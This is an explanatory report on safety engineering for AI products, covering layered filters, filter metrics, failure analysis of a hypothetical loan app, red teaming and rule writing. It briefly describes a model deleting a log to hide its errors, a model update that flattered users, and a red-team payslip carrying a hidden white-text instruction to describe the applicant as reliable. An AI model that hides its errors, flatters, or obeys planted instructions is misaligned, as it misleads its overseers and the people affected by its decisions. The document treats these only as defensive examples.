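# Safety engineering of AI products: everyday controls, conflicts between values, and why the work is undervalued

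## What safety work on AI products consists of, and who does it

Companies that sell chatbots, coding assistants and other AI products employ people to keep those products from doing harm. These employees write rules of use, decide who gets access to what, build filters, look for abuse in the traffic, and repair the product when something goes wrong. Here, product safety engineering means finding out how an AI product could cause harm, and building, running and repairing the controls against it. A safeguard is any such control, whether a filter, a permission or a person who checks. The most common names for this work inside companies are trust and safety, a profession older than chatbots that writes and enforces rules against abuse of online services, and responsible AI, which also covers fairness, privacy and transparency.

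Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. That number is a better measure of workload than of danger, since Anthropic also acts against accounts that break its commercial terms or its rules on supported regions.

### One request and the controls around it

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to sort the invoices in a shared folder and delete the duplicates. The chatbot has a file tool, which lets its model open, move and delete files in that folder. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published enough about their controls to piece together a composite of what happens next, though a given product may not have every step or follow this order.

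The first controls apply to user accounts. OpenAI requires proof of identity or age for some accounts, warns users about activity that seems to break its rules, and suspends some accounts temporarily and closes others permanently. Users can appeal. Blocking an abuser is harder when another firm has built the chatbot on OpenAI's model. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, recommends that such firms send a stable code for each user, so that OpenAI can block one abuser without cutting off the whole firm.

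The account check is based on the usage policy, the published rules on what people may do with the product. The policy takes effect only when developers train the model on it, build filters to match it, or copy parts of it into the system instructions, the standing text that the model receives before a conversation. Parker Barnes, a product manager for the safety of Google's Gemini models, recommends these instructions as a cheap first safeguard in *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, an episode of Google's podcast on running software at scale. Developers can change the instructions at any time. Barnes adds that the instructions are no guarantee, because models do not follow every one.

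The next control is the input filter, usually a classifier, which is a model that sorts content or behaviour into categories such as allowed and forbidden. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once, each a version of Claude that engineers have prompted or fine-tuned to detect one kind of harm. A separate program compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. The invoice request passes. If a classifier had detected signs of malware, Anthropic could have given the model extra instructions to steer its answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stopped the answer altogether. OpenAI holds back some replies on biology and cybersecurity while a further automatic check runs. Its help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, says that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean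 the user broke a rule.

The model then carries out the request. Its training is also a safeguard, because developers have taught it to decline certain requests. The file tool's permissions are another. Under the rule of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access its task needs, the tool would reach only the shared folder. An output filter examines the reply before the user sees it. In the simplest kind, which Barnes describes, a second language model checks whether the reply violates one of the rules, and the system withholds the reply if it does. Such checks cost money. Stamos (2026), in *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for a Stanford course on trust and safety, says that a safety model of this sort at OpenAI uses up to 16 percent of the computing power that runs the company's models.

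The exchange also leaves a log, and some abuse shows up only there, because each message in a large spam or propaganda operation can look innocent. Anthropic uses software that summarizes individual interactions, then searches the summaries for patterns across the account. A person reviews anything that stands out. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes reviewers who know the company's policies, have restricted access to user data and judge a flagged conversation in context, though the invoices would almost certainly never reach them.

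### How a system should work and how it should fail

None of these controls makes the chatbot better at sorting invoices. In 2025 Yonatan Zunger, a security executive at Microsoft, distinguished product engineering, which concerns how a system should work, from safety engineering, which concerns how it should fail. For the file tool, a product engineer wants the model to recognise two copies of one invoice under different names. A safety engineer assumes the tool will one day delete the only copy of a file, and asks whether the user can recover it from a bin, whether the tool requires confirmation before deleting forty files at once, who hears about the failure, and whether that person can switch the tool off. A better model makes such failures rarer, but the safety engineer still has to answer these questions.

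Jeffrey Snover similarly complains in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety category error* (2026) that people who talk about "AI safety" treat the technology as a whole system, when it is one component of a system. He urges readers to build safe systems instead of waiting for AI itself to be safe.

The line is less clear in daily work. Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, a tech lead on the Gemini safety team and Barnes's fellow guest on the Google podcast, spent years on search ranking, where it was easy to tell safety work from quality work. With a chatbot, which takes any question, the two overlap. Ferreira gives the example of a model that flatters its users, and leaves open whether that is a safety problem or a quality problem. Zunger's distinction suggests that flattery becomes a safety matter once somebody asks what it does to a user who is unwell.

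### Who does it

Policy staff write the rules. Frazier and Fuller (2025) describe this work at OpenAI in an episode of *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law. Brian Fuller, a product policy lead with a law degree, belongs to a group that is responsible for every rule on user behaviour and advises the teams that build products. A team with a new idea brings sketches and a list of features, and the group calls in people from across the company to work out what could go wrong. Keeping up with regulators in Brussels and Washington takes a good part of the remaining time. The group is part of OpenAI's strategy organisation, and Fuller says the two things that inform all its decisions are the company's long-term business goals and the regulatory climate. Unlike an outside inspector, the group therefore has a stake in the launches it advises on.

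Enforcement is shift work. OpenAI's 2026 advertisement for a *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst* in Singapore describes a job on a team that covers all hours, with a work week that can run from Saturday to Wednesday. The analyst handles escalations, which are problems passed up to someone with the authority to act on them. These may concern fraud, privacy, a regulator's demand or a user in danger. The analyst also runs the response when it is unclear how law or policy applies, reviews colleagues' decisions for consistency, and reports trends to the people who write policy and tune the models. OpenAI warns applicants that they may see sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing material.

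Other staff monitor the controls themselves. OpenAI's *Technical Operations Analyst*, a London post, involves building dashboards and alerts, choosing which cases reviewers should sample, setting the thresholds at which a filter acts, and maintaining "golden datasets", which are examples with agreed labels used to test filters. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* seeks researchers to search past usage for patterns of abuse, build a detector, try it on a slice of live traffic, and then either pass it to a production team or drop it. They also work on over-refusal, in which a model declines requests it should have answered. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators follow a single case from the first odd signal to the people behind it, where the evidence allows, then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the filters.

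Engineers close to the model do the repairs, which Ferreira compares to "changing the wheel while the bus is running." Ferreira says that blocking the exact wording of an attack is very quick, but the block fails as soon as somebody rephrases it. A small, targeted round of training takes a couple of hours, plus a couple more to deploy. A broader patch takes weeks, mostly because people must first design it and assemble the data.

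Security staff guard accounts, keys and the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters or logs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that few people be able to access the weights without someone else's approval. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks.

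Job advertisements describe the week an employer hopes for, and podcast guests speak as employees, so the real work is probably messier than this.

Many of the people and most of the methods came from older fields. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, earlier built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and worked on threat intelligence at Google, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. Content moderation on social media supplied the review queue and the appeal. Computer security supplied least privilege and red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Industrial safety is the oldest source. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) lists its traditional steps: defining the conditions in which a system will operate, breaking them into scenarios, looking for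 hazards in each, and rating every harm by likelihood and severity. Fuller's group does something similar when it draws up a matrix of risks for a new product.

Stamos, who teaches trust and safety, says the profession has decades of experience with problems the AI safety field "is just discovering." The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* describes responsible AI and trust and safety as often siloed, but says practitioners in the two fields already talk to each other a good deal.

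### Measuring a filter

Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* acknowledges that the company's filters produce both false positives, where they flag harmless use as harmful, and false negatives, where they fail to flag harmful use. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a false positive that its reporter encountered in June 2026, when the question "What is protein?" was enough to make Claude Fable 5's filters downgrade the service. Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

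Staff judge a filter by counting such errors. Suppose that 1,000 requests come in and that 50 of them are harmful (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Harmless requests | 40 (false positives) | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all use that is harmful, here 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the filter flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 40 of 80, or 50 percent. The filter wrongly flags only about 4 percent of harmless requests, but half its flags are mistakes because harmless requests are far more numerous. Precision drops further as abuse gets rarer. A stricter threshold would flag fewer of the 40 innocent users but let more harmful requests through.

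Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. A reviewer can read all 80 flagged cases in an afternoon, but to learn about the 10 misses, someone has to sample the 920 unflagged cases. Barnes also recommends a cruder check, which is to watch the share of traffic that the filter flags. If that share jumps from 5 to 10 percent, the users, the model or the filter has probably changed.

### Misuse, misalignment, accidents and frontier risk

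Shah and colleagues sort harms by who, if anyone, is the adversary, because a hostile person and a hostile machine call for different defences. Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system for a bad purpose, such as having the file tool search a stolen folder for passwords. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims its developer did not intend, as when the model sorts files badly and then deletes the log to hide it. A mistake, the paper's term for an accident, is harm that the system causes without knowing it would, such as deleting the only copy of a tax return that it took for a duplicate. An ordinary error, such as a misspelled file name, does no significant harm and is a quality problem. The paper adds structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations and systems, and which no single developer could prevent by changing its own product.

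These boundaries are conventions. Shah and colleagues admit that their groups overlap, and they count a system as "knowing" about a harm even when it has only learned an instinctive bias. The expert report summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* divides the risks differently, grouping unreliable behaviour and loss of control together as malfunctions.

Frontier-risk researchers study catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Stamos reports that OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, these researchers measure and forecast what new models can do and try to prepare safeguards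 for extreme threats that may come later.

This research differs from product safety engineering mainly in the evidence available. A product team learns from incidents, but Shah and colleagues argue that nobody can wait for a catastrophe before deciding how to prevent it, so the research has to start before there is clear evidence of the dangerous capability. By contrast, they leave mistakes out of their paper because testing and other standard practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect the same practices to work about as well on the mistakes of AI systems.

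The tools, however, are largely the same. In the developer guide mentioned above, OpenAI describes a classifier that sorts requests by risk. A customer that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets error messages and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. At present OpenAI may also block individual users for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. It uses the filter, the emails and the bans to keep people from making weapons. When the classifier flags a biologist by mistake, the error is both a frontier-risk false positive and a customer support problem.

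OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes defences against hacking that have much the same layers as the invoice request went through: trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later detection in the records. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported stronger protections against harmful cyber actions by the model "whether that’s due to misuse or misalignment." OpenAI also began monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the public version uses a tool. It would therefore monitor the model's own conduct even when a file tool running on Astra was sorting invoices. Anthropic has a research team that develops monitoring for both misuse and misalignment, and works closely with the larger organisation that maintains user policies and runs the safeguards.

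Ferreira recalls that one team at Google used to fix problems with the current model while another studied the risks of future ones. Ferreira says the two now work together because models arrive so quickly that research which once had two years now has a few months, and has to go straight into a product. Ferreira finds this pace worrying. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that the bigger challenge is now getting safety work done inside a company with competing constraints, rather than figuring out what work to do.

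## Planning for failure before launch

Zunger's distinction between how a system should work and how it should fail leads to a safety plan, which lists what can go wrong with a system and what its builders will do about each failure. In *How to deploy AI safely*, Zunger bases the plan on three principles that are not specific to AI, and suggests they would also work for a school field trip.

The plan covers the whole business process, including the people in it. A bank that buys a chatbot still designs the procedure in which its staff use it, and has to plan for failures of that procedure. The plan includes any failure that somebody would have to respond to, from a data breach to an embarrassing newspaper story. Zunger distrusts strict divisions of labour here, because nobody deals with a fault if the security team thinks it is a privacy problem and the privacy team thinks it is a security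 problem.

Each foreseeable failure needs a plan, though the plan can be modest. Engineers can redesign the system so that the failure does less damage, let another part of the system compensate for it, or make sure that someone will notice it and be able to respond. Slides from LeadDev (2024), which serves engineering managers, also list eliminating the failure. For example, removing a file tool's ability to delete files prevents it from deleting the wrong invoice.

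Planning for failure starts with the first idea for the project and continues until the system shuts down. Zunger wants teams to revise their list of possible failures whenever new customer requests change how the product should work.

Zunger assumes that errors are inherent in AI, so AI is probably the wrong tool for a task that needs the right answer every time. Companies already know how to get reliable work from people, who also make mistakes. Zunger therefore suggests imagining a room full of well-meaning, inexperienced new hires in place of the AI and asking what checks the company would want. For AI that can take consequential actions, Microsoft similarly advises deciding when a newcomer should stop and ask, and what the newcomer should show a supervisor.

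### The loan app

Zunger's example is a hypothetical app that helps loan officers at a bank. Suppose it gathers an applicant's records, summarises them and shows the summary to an officer, who decides on the loan. Zunger lists five errors that can occur in any such analysis, whether a person or a machine does it. The input may be wrong, or it may be right but mean something other than the analyst assumes. The summary may contain something the records do not support (a hallucination), or omit something that changes their meaning. Every summary also stresses some facts over others, and this one may stress facts the bank never meant to weigh.

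Misread data are the hardest of these to picture. Suppose the app needs the average length of an applicant's continuous employment over the past five years, but the source supplies the average length of their jobs. The two figures match for someone who has kept one job. But a consultant who has gone straight from one six-month contract to the next gets 6 months instead of 60, even though every record is true and no software has crashed.

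The table follows an application through the bank. The kinds of error and most of the countermeasures come from Zunger's rules, but the details are invented.

| Stage | What could go wrong | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The app fetches an old credit file, or one for another person of the same name | Match on two identifiers, show the date of every record, ask the applicant to confirm the facts |
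| Analysis | The app misreads job length, invents a missed payment, or omits the letter that explains one | Define every field exactly, link each statement to its record, test on files with known answers |
| Presentation | The officer reads "no defaults found" as good news when the search had failed | Use different wording for "none" and "could not check", and try the screen out on officers |
| Decision | The officer gives weight to whatever the summary stresses, such as a postcode | Write down the lending criteria, send large loans and a random sample to a second reviewer, log which facts go with refusals |
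| Revision | The applicant sends a corrected payslip, but the old summary stays on file | Rebuild the summary when a document changes, and name someone who can reopen the decision |

Several of these repairs change a part of the product far from the fault. The bank cannot guarantee that a language model will never invent a missed payment, but it can have the screen link every missed payment to its record, and an invented one will have no link. Some gaps have no such workaround. A panellist in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) complained that some organisations make credit and bank loan decisions with insufficient data, and better wording on a screen will not supply the missing data.

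### The loan officer as a safeguard

Most of the table is still necessary when a human makes the decision, because the officer knows the applicant mainly through the app. If the summary omits the letter about the missed payment, nothing on the screen prompts the officer to look for it. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found significant racial bias in language models on mortgage-lending tasks, and warns that even a summary or risk flag can carry such bias into a human's judgement.

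In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants for a loan or a job, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task. Some participants decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which model they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

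Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into discrimination against women. The bias reversed even though the model's influence was weak. When the model graded one applicant well above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always taking the advice. The stakes were a few euros and the advice was a table of grades, so the effect in a real bank could be larger or smaller.

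Some designs show the officer a warning when the model's prediction is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the officer may still accept an unfairly negative prediction, or may overrule a favourable one and refuse the loan. The same paper sees a benefit when the officer knows something about an applicant that the data lack, and HIIG, a German research institute, calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. An officer can catch errors that the software cannot, but only with help, so a safety plan has to allow for the officer's failures too. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed afterwards wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether they had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, along with continuous monitoring of the outcomes.

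### Two methods from industry

The table above contains whatever its author happened to think of. Older industries have procedures that make the search less haphazard. Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s, first in military technology and later in the Apollo programme. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe its steps. The team lists everything a system has to do, then asks of each function how it could go wrong, with what effect and from what cause. It scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number. One row for the loan app might look like this, with invented scores:

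| FMEA step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Report how steadily the applicant has worked |
| Failure mode | The app reads average job length as continuous employment |
| Effect | The bank refuses creditworthy consultants (severity 7) |
| Cause | Two departments use the same field name differently (likelihood 4) |
| Existing control | The officer might notice (difficulty of detection 8) |
| Risk priority number | 7 × 4 × 8 = 224 |
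| Action | Define the field exactly, and add a consultant's file to the tests |

If the action lowers the likelihood to 2 and the difficulty of detection to 3, the number drops to 42. The severity stays the same because a wrong refusal is just as bad for the consultant when it does happen. Multiplying the scores can also rank a ruinous failure that is rare and easy to detect (10 × 2 × 2 = 40) below a moderate nuisance (4 × 4 × 4 = 64), so a team that works strictly down the list will fix the nuisance first.

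In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers examine how each part of a system could fail. Nancy Leveson of MIT argued in the early 2000s that accidents in complex systems often come from interactions between parts that have not failed. Leveson and John Thomas developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem.

For the loan app, the analyst starts from a loss, such as a creditworthy person going without a loan. The analyst then identifies a hazard, which is a state of the system that could lead to the loss. Here, the hazard is that officers are deciding on summaries that do not match the files. Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. The officer controls the application by approving or refusing it, and gets feedback about the applicant from the summary. For each action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to leave it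 out, to take it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

The last step is to find scenarios that would lead the officer to take a wrong action, such as refusing an applicant who meets the bank's criteria. In one scenario, the summary omits the letter in which another lender admits that the missed payment was its own mistake. The officer believes that the applicant defaulted, and refuses. The bank never discovers the error, because a refused applicant has no chance to repay. The officer must therefore open the source record before relying on it to refuse an applicant, and the bank must regularly re-examine a sample of refusals.

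Google engineers describe a failure of feedback in an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals. One of Google's programs trims the computing quota of any service that uses less than its share. In 2021 the usage figure it received for a critical service was far too low, and the program, working as designed, calculated a much smaller quota. Google delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody received notice. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage. The engineers had examined the formula for setting quotas closely but had given much less scrutiny to the figures that went into it.

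### What practitioners made of the methods

Two groups of researchers asked AI practitioners about such methods in studies from 2022. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten.

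Participants strongly agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to work they described as improvised. They liked that STPA begins with the people who could be hurt. They noticed that FMEA does not systematically cover how people interact with a model, and doubted that either method would suit a system with no fixed use, such as a large language model. Many expected trouble adopting the methods at their companies. One product manager called them "so far from where our engineering culture is at." These are first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, so they are better evidence about the companies than about the methods.

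Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, contacted 37 people, mostly through personal connections, and interviewed eight for half an hour each. Only one mentioned a formal process that their company tracked, and even that company had trouble keeping up with the pace of development. Teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets. One interviewee had devised a new method, which the company liked in principle but found too complicated for the schedule. A designer on another team missed the hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title." Eight people cannot represent an industry, and the low response may reflect concern about liability, since a written record of known hazards can become evidence. Martelaro and colleagues also cite safety researchers who question how useful some of these methods are even in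 older industries, where firms often use them because regulators require them.

Later work supplies some of what the interviewees asked for. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to an early warning system for sepsis in premature infants, a program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The main steps carried over, but they had to widen the idea of a loss to include things like privacy and creativity. They also found that when a hospital requires physicians to use the sepsis warning, the software in effect controls the physicians. The same would happen at a bank that made officers justify every departure from the summary. Retraining or wider use can also give an AI system abilities that its safeguards were not built for, a source of accidents that traditional STPA does not usually consider. The authors concede that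 the results depend on the analyst's values and care.

Vinay's *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists fifteen ways that applications built on language models go wrong, including calling the wrong tool and changing behaviour between versions. A team could use this list to fill in the failure column of an FMEA. Frontier-risk researchers have also taken up STPA. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the requirement that safeguards and oversight always match what the deployed model can do.

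The best evidence that STPA is practical comes from Google. Its engineers report in the USENIX article that each analysis took engineer-weeks and that together the analyses found hundreds of scenarios before any of them caused an outage. It is unknown how many would have caused one. Google is also adapting the method to make it quicker for commercial software, according to Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. Google recounts that the method was hard to teach because all seven participants in a first class brought different software systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each to give useful comments.

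### Layers that fail together

Most plans rely on several safeguards in a row. Suppose the bank has three checks for false statements in a summary: a program that compares the summary with the records, a second language model that reviews it, and the officer. Each misses 10 percent of false statements. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so 10 of every 10,000 false statements reach a decision.

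Now suppose that 5 percent of the 10,000 false statements get past all three layers for a shared reason. At least 500 then get through, fifty times as many as if the layers failed independently. If each layer still misses 10 percent overall, it misses 500 of the other 9,500, or about 5.3 percent. The chance that all three miss the same one is then about 0.015 percent, which adds only one or two cases. A fourth layer with the same weakness would catch none of the 500, but one that worked differently and caught 90 percent of them would leave 50.

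Reasons for the loan app's checks to fail together are easy to find. If the payroll feed supplies the wrong figure for job length, the summary will match the record, so the program, the second model and the officer will all pass it. Asking the applicant to confirm the figure would catch the error, because the applicant's knowledge does not come from the feed.

Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this tendency is stronger among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet at least one model had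 the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that judges from different providers shared errors about as often as judges from the same provider. This seems to conflict with the 2025 finding about developers, though the tasks differed. Using a different type of model may not solve the problem either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built specifically to make decisions.

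This weakens Zunger's own recommendation to send a random sample of decisions to several reviewers and pass disagreements up to someone more experienced. The method exposes vague criteria and isolated mistakes, but when all the reviewers make the same mistake, they agree, so the case never reaches the more experienced person.

### Tests, red teams and launch review

Zunger expects testing to take up a much larger share of an AI project than of a traditional software project, and coding a smaller share. It is easy to build an AI product that works in the two cases its makers thought of. A good library of test cases covers the intended uses and what a confused user or an attacker might do. Several people should independently decide the right answer to each case, because if they disagree, the criteria for a right answer are probably unclear.

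Passing the tests does not rule out a fault. If the system processes 300 realistic applications without inventing a debt, the true error rate could still be 1 percent, because a fault that common would not appear in 300 trials about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05). At a bank with 20,000 applications a year, that rate would affect 200 people.

Fixed tests also cover only the failures someone has already imagined, so companies use red teams to look for new faults in a particular product. Schneier (2025), in *On Generative AI Security*, lists eight lessons that Microsoft's red team drew from testing 100 AI products. The first is to understand what the system can do and where people will use it. Another is that red teaming differs from safety benchmarking, which puts the same questions to every model and produces a score. With the loan app, a tester might hide an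 instruction in a payslip, in white text, for the model to describe the applicant as reliable. If the trick works, it is added to the safety plan and becomes a permanent test case. The engineers then fix the app and let the testers try again. Microsoft's team found that automation helps to test for more risks, but that people remain crucial and the work is never complete.

In Zunger's account, a launch reviewer then reads the safety plan and asks whether it covers everything that might go wrong, including surprises, and whether the proposed solutions make sense. A reviewer with authority can hold back the loan app until someone has tested the link between statements and records, or until the plan names a person who can reopen a refusal.

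Many reviewers lack that authority. Participants from four of the six companies in the study by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues reported formal ethics reviews, but where the review is optional, a product team can skip it. Some assessors had no power to act on what they found. A full repair could take months or years, and the product team's priorities and resources determined which repairs went ahead. Managers can also launch despite objections, as OpenAI's did in 2025 with an update that some of its testers had doubts about.

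A thorough plan also doesn't settle whether a product should exist. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender, which hazard analysis might make slightly safer without resolving the objection that this judgement should not be automated at all.

Approval applies to the product as it was when reviewed. A new model version or a new group of customers can make the plan outdated. The people interviewed in 2022 knew of no rigorous way to find social and ethical harms after launch unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them.

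## Writing rules that people and machines can apply

Safety plans often contain instructions that are too vague to enforce, such as "the chatbot must not help with harassment." A reviewer has to decide whether a furious letter to a landlord counts as harassment, and a classifier has to label far more such cases with less information. Policy staff therefore turn the instruction into a rule with a definition, examples and consequences.

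### From an aim to a rule

A hypothetical rule for a general-purpose chatbot might read, "Harassment is an attempt to frighten, humiliate or wear down a real, identifiable person who has not agreed to it." "Real" excludes the villain of a novel, "identifiable" excludes complaints about landlords in general, and "has not agreed" excludes users who want the chatbot to make fun of them. "Attempt" lets the company act before any harm is done, which is useful because the company rarely hears from the victim.

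The drafter then lists protected uses, such as a harsh but honest review, a complaint to an employer, satire of a politician, and a request for help from a victim who pastes in abusive messages. A crude filter will misclassify the victim's request because the pasted messages are as abusive as anything the rule forbids. The forbidden uses include insults to send to a classmate, messages to someone who has asked for no contact, and posts under false names that all attack one person.

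Examples near the line between allowed and forbidden requests are the most useful part of a rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes several on abuse and hate. The model should roast a short, balding professor who asks for it. If a user wants taunts to use on a gay schoolmate, the model should refuse and offer jokes that put nobody down. It may write a roommate advertisement that excludes parents, but not one that excludes white people.

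The invented rule also needs harder cases. The chatbot may write a birthday roast of a friend, unless the user mentions that the friend will hate it. It may write a third reminder to someone who owes the user money, as long as the reminder is only about the debt. The drafter records the reason beside each decision, because the next case will be slightly different.

Severity levels connect the definition to an action:

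| Level | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One request for a cruel message to a colleague | The model declines and offers help with the quarrel |
| 2 | Repeated requests for messages to a former partner who has asked for no contact | Refusal, a warning, and human review if it happens again within 30 days |
| 3 | Dozens of posts under false names against one person | Suspension and review of the whole account |
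| 4 | A threat of violence that includes the victim's address | Immediate block, and escalation to staff who can decide whether to call the police |

Where to set these thresholds depends on how the company weighs safety against privacy and freedom.

The company should tell a penalized user which clause it applied and let them appeal to someone other than the original reviewer. The rule's drafter should see the results of appeals, since repeated successful appeals on one clause suggest that it is badly worded. The rule should also have a version number and a date for its next revision, say in six months.

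Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributes that year's revision to user feedback, new products, regulation and the company's enforcement priorities. One such product is the agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. An agent can send harassing messages as well as write them, so Anthropic has a separate rule against using agents to coordinate harassment campaigns.

### Four versions of one rule

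The company now has to rewrite the rule for four kinds of reader:

| Version | Reader | The harassment rule in that version |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Customers | "Do not use the service to harass, threaten or humiliate anyone." |
| Reviewer's guide | Staff | The full definition, the examples and the severity table, with an instruction to read the whole conversation and check for earlier warnings |
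| Training guidance | The people who train the model | How a good reply looks: decline the taunts, offer help with the quarrel, do not lecture |
| Classifier prompt | A model that sorts text | "Answer VIOLATION if the user is trying to frighten or humiliate a real person who has not agreed. Answer SAFE if the user quotes abuse to get help." |

Some differences between the versions are deliberate. An archived Anthropic usage policy bans using its products to shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully or harass individuals. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the model avoids abuse by default, but a user can override this with an explicit request if no other principle forbids it. OpenAI explains there that the Spec leaves out some things its usage policies prohibit, such as spam and scams, because the violation lies in what people do with the text afterwards. A model that writes a cruel poem cannot determine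 whether the user will read it once to a friend who laughs or send it to a stranger every day, while a reviewer who can see months of account activity is more likely to find out.

Other differences are accidental. Suppose the policy team decides in March to allow birthday roasts. It updates the reviewer's guide the same day and the classifier prompt in April, but the model in use finished training in January and still refuses. If a user complains, a reviewer will say the request was fine, but the model will refuse it again when the user retries.

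OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists such delays among the reasons its models depart from the Spec. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it never covers every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the example of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users excessively even though OpenAI's specification prohibited this.

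Barnes said on Google's podcast that in some products, different people write parts of the system instructions, so the model sometimes receives two opposite instructions. Barnes wants engineers to be able to see everything the model receives, including material the product pulls in from other sources.

One defence is to keep a single set of labelled cases and run it through all four versions after every change. If the birthday roast passes the reviewer's guide but fails the classifier, the team can find the mismatch before a user does. OpenAI has published a similar set of test scenarios for its Spec, though it tests only the model. The company reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, but says a small part of the gain comes from judging old models by rules written after their release.

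### Testing whether a rule is clear

OpenAI has a good informal standard for a clear rule. One reader should be able to take a realistic request and write an answer that another reader recognises as inside or outside the lines. To measure this, a team can give two reviewers the same rule and the same 100 items, and keep them from conferring. Suppose they decide as follows:

| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B clears | Total |
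|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Reviewer A clears | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 items out of 100, which sounds excellent. But most of the items are harmless, and two people who cleared nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

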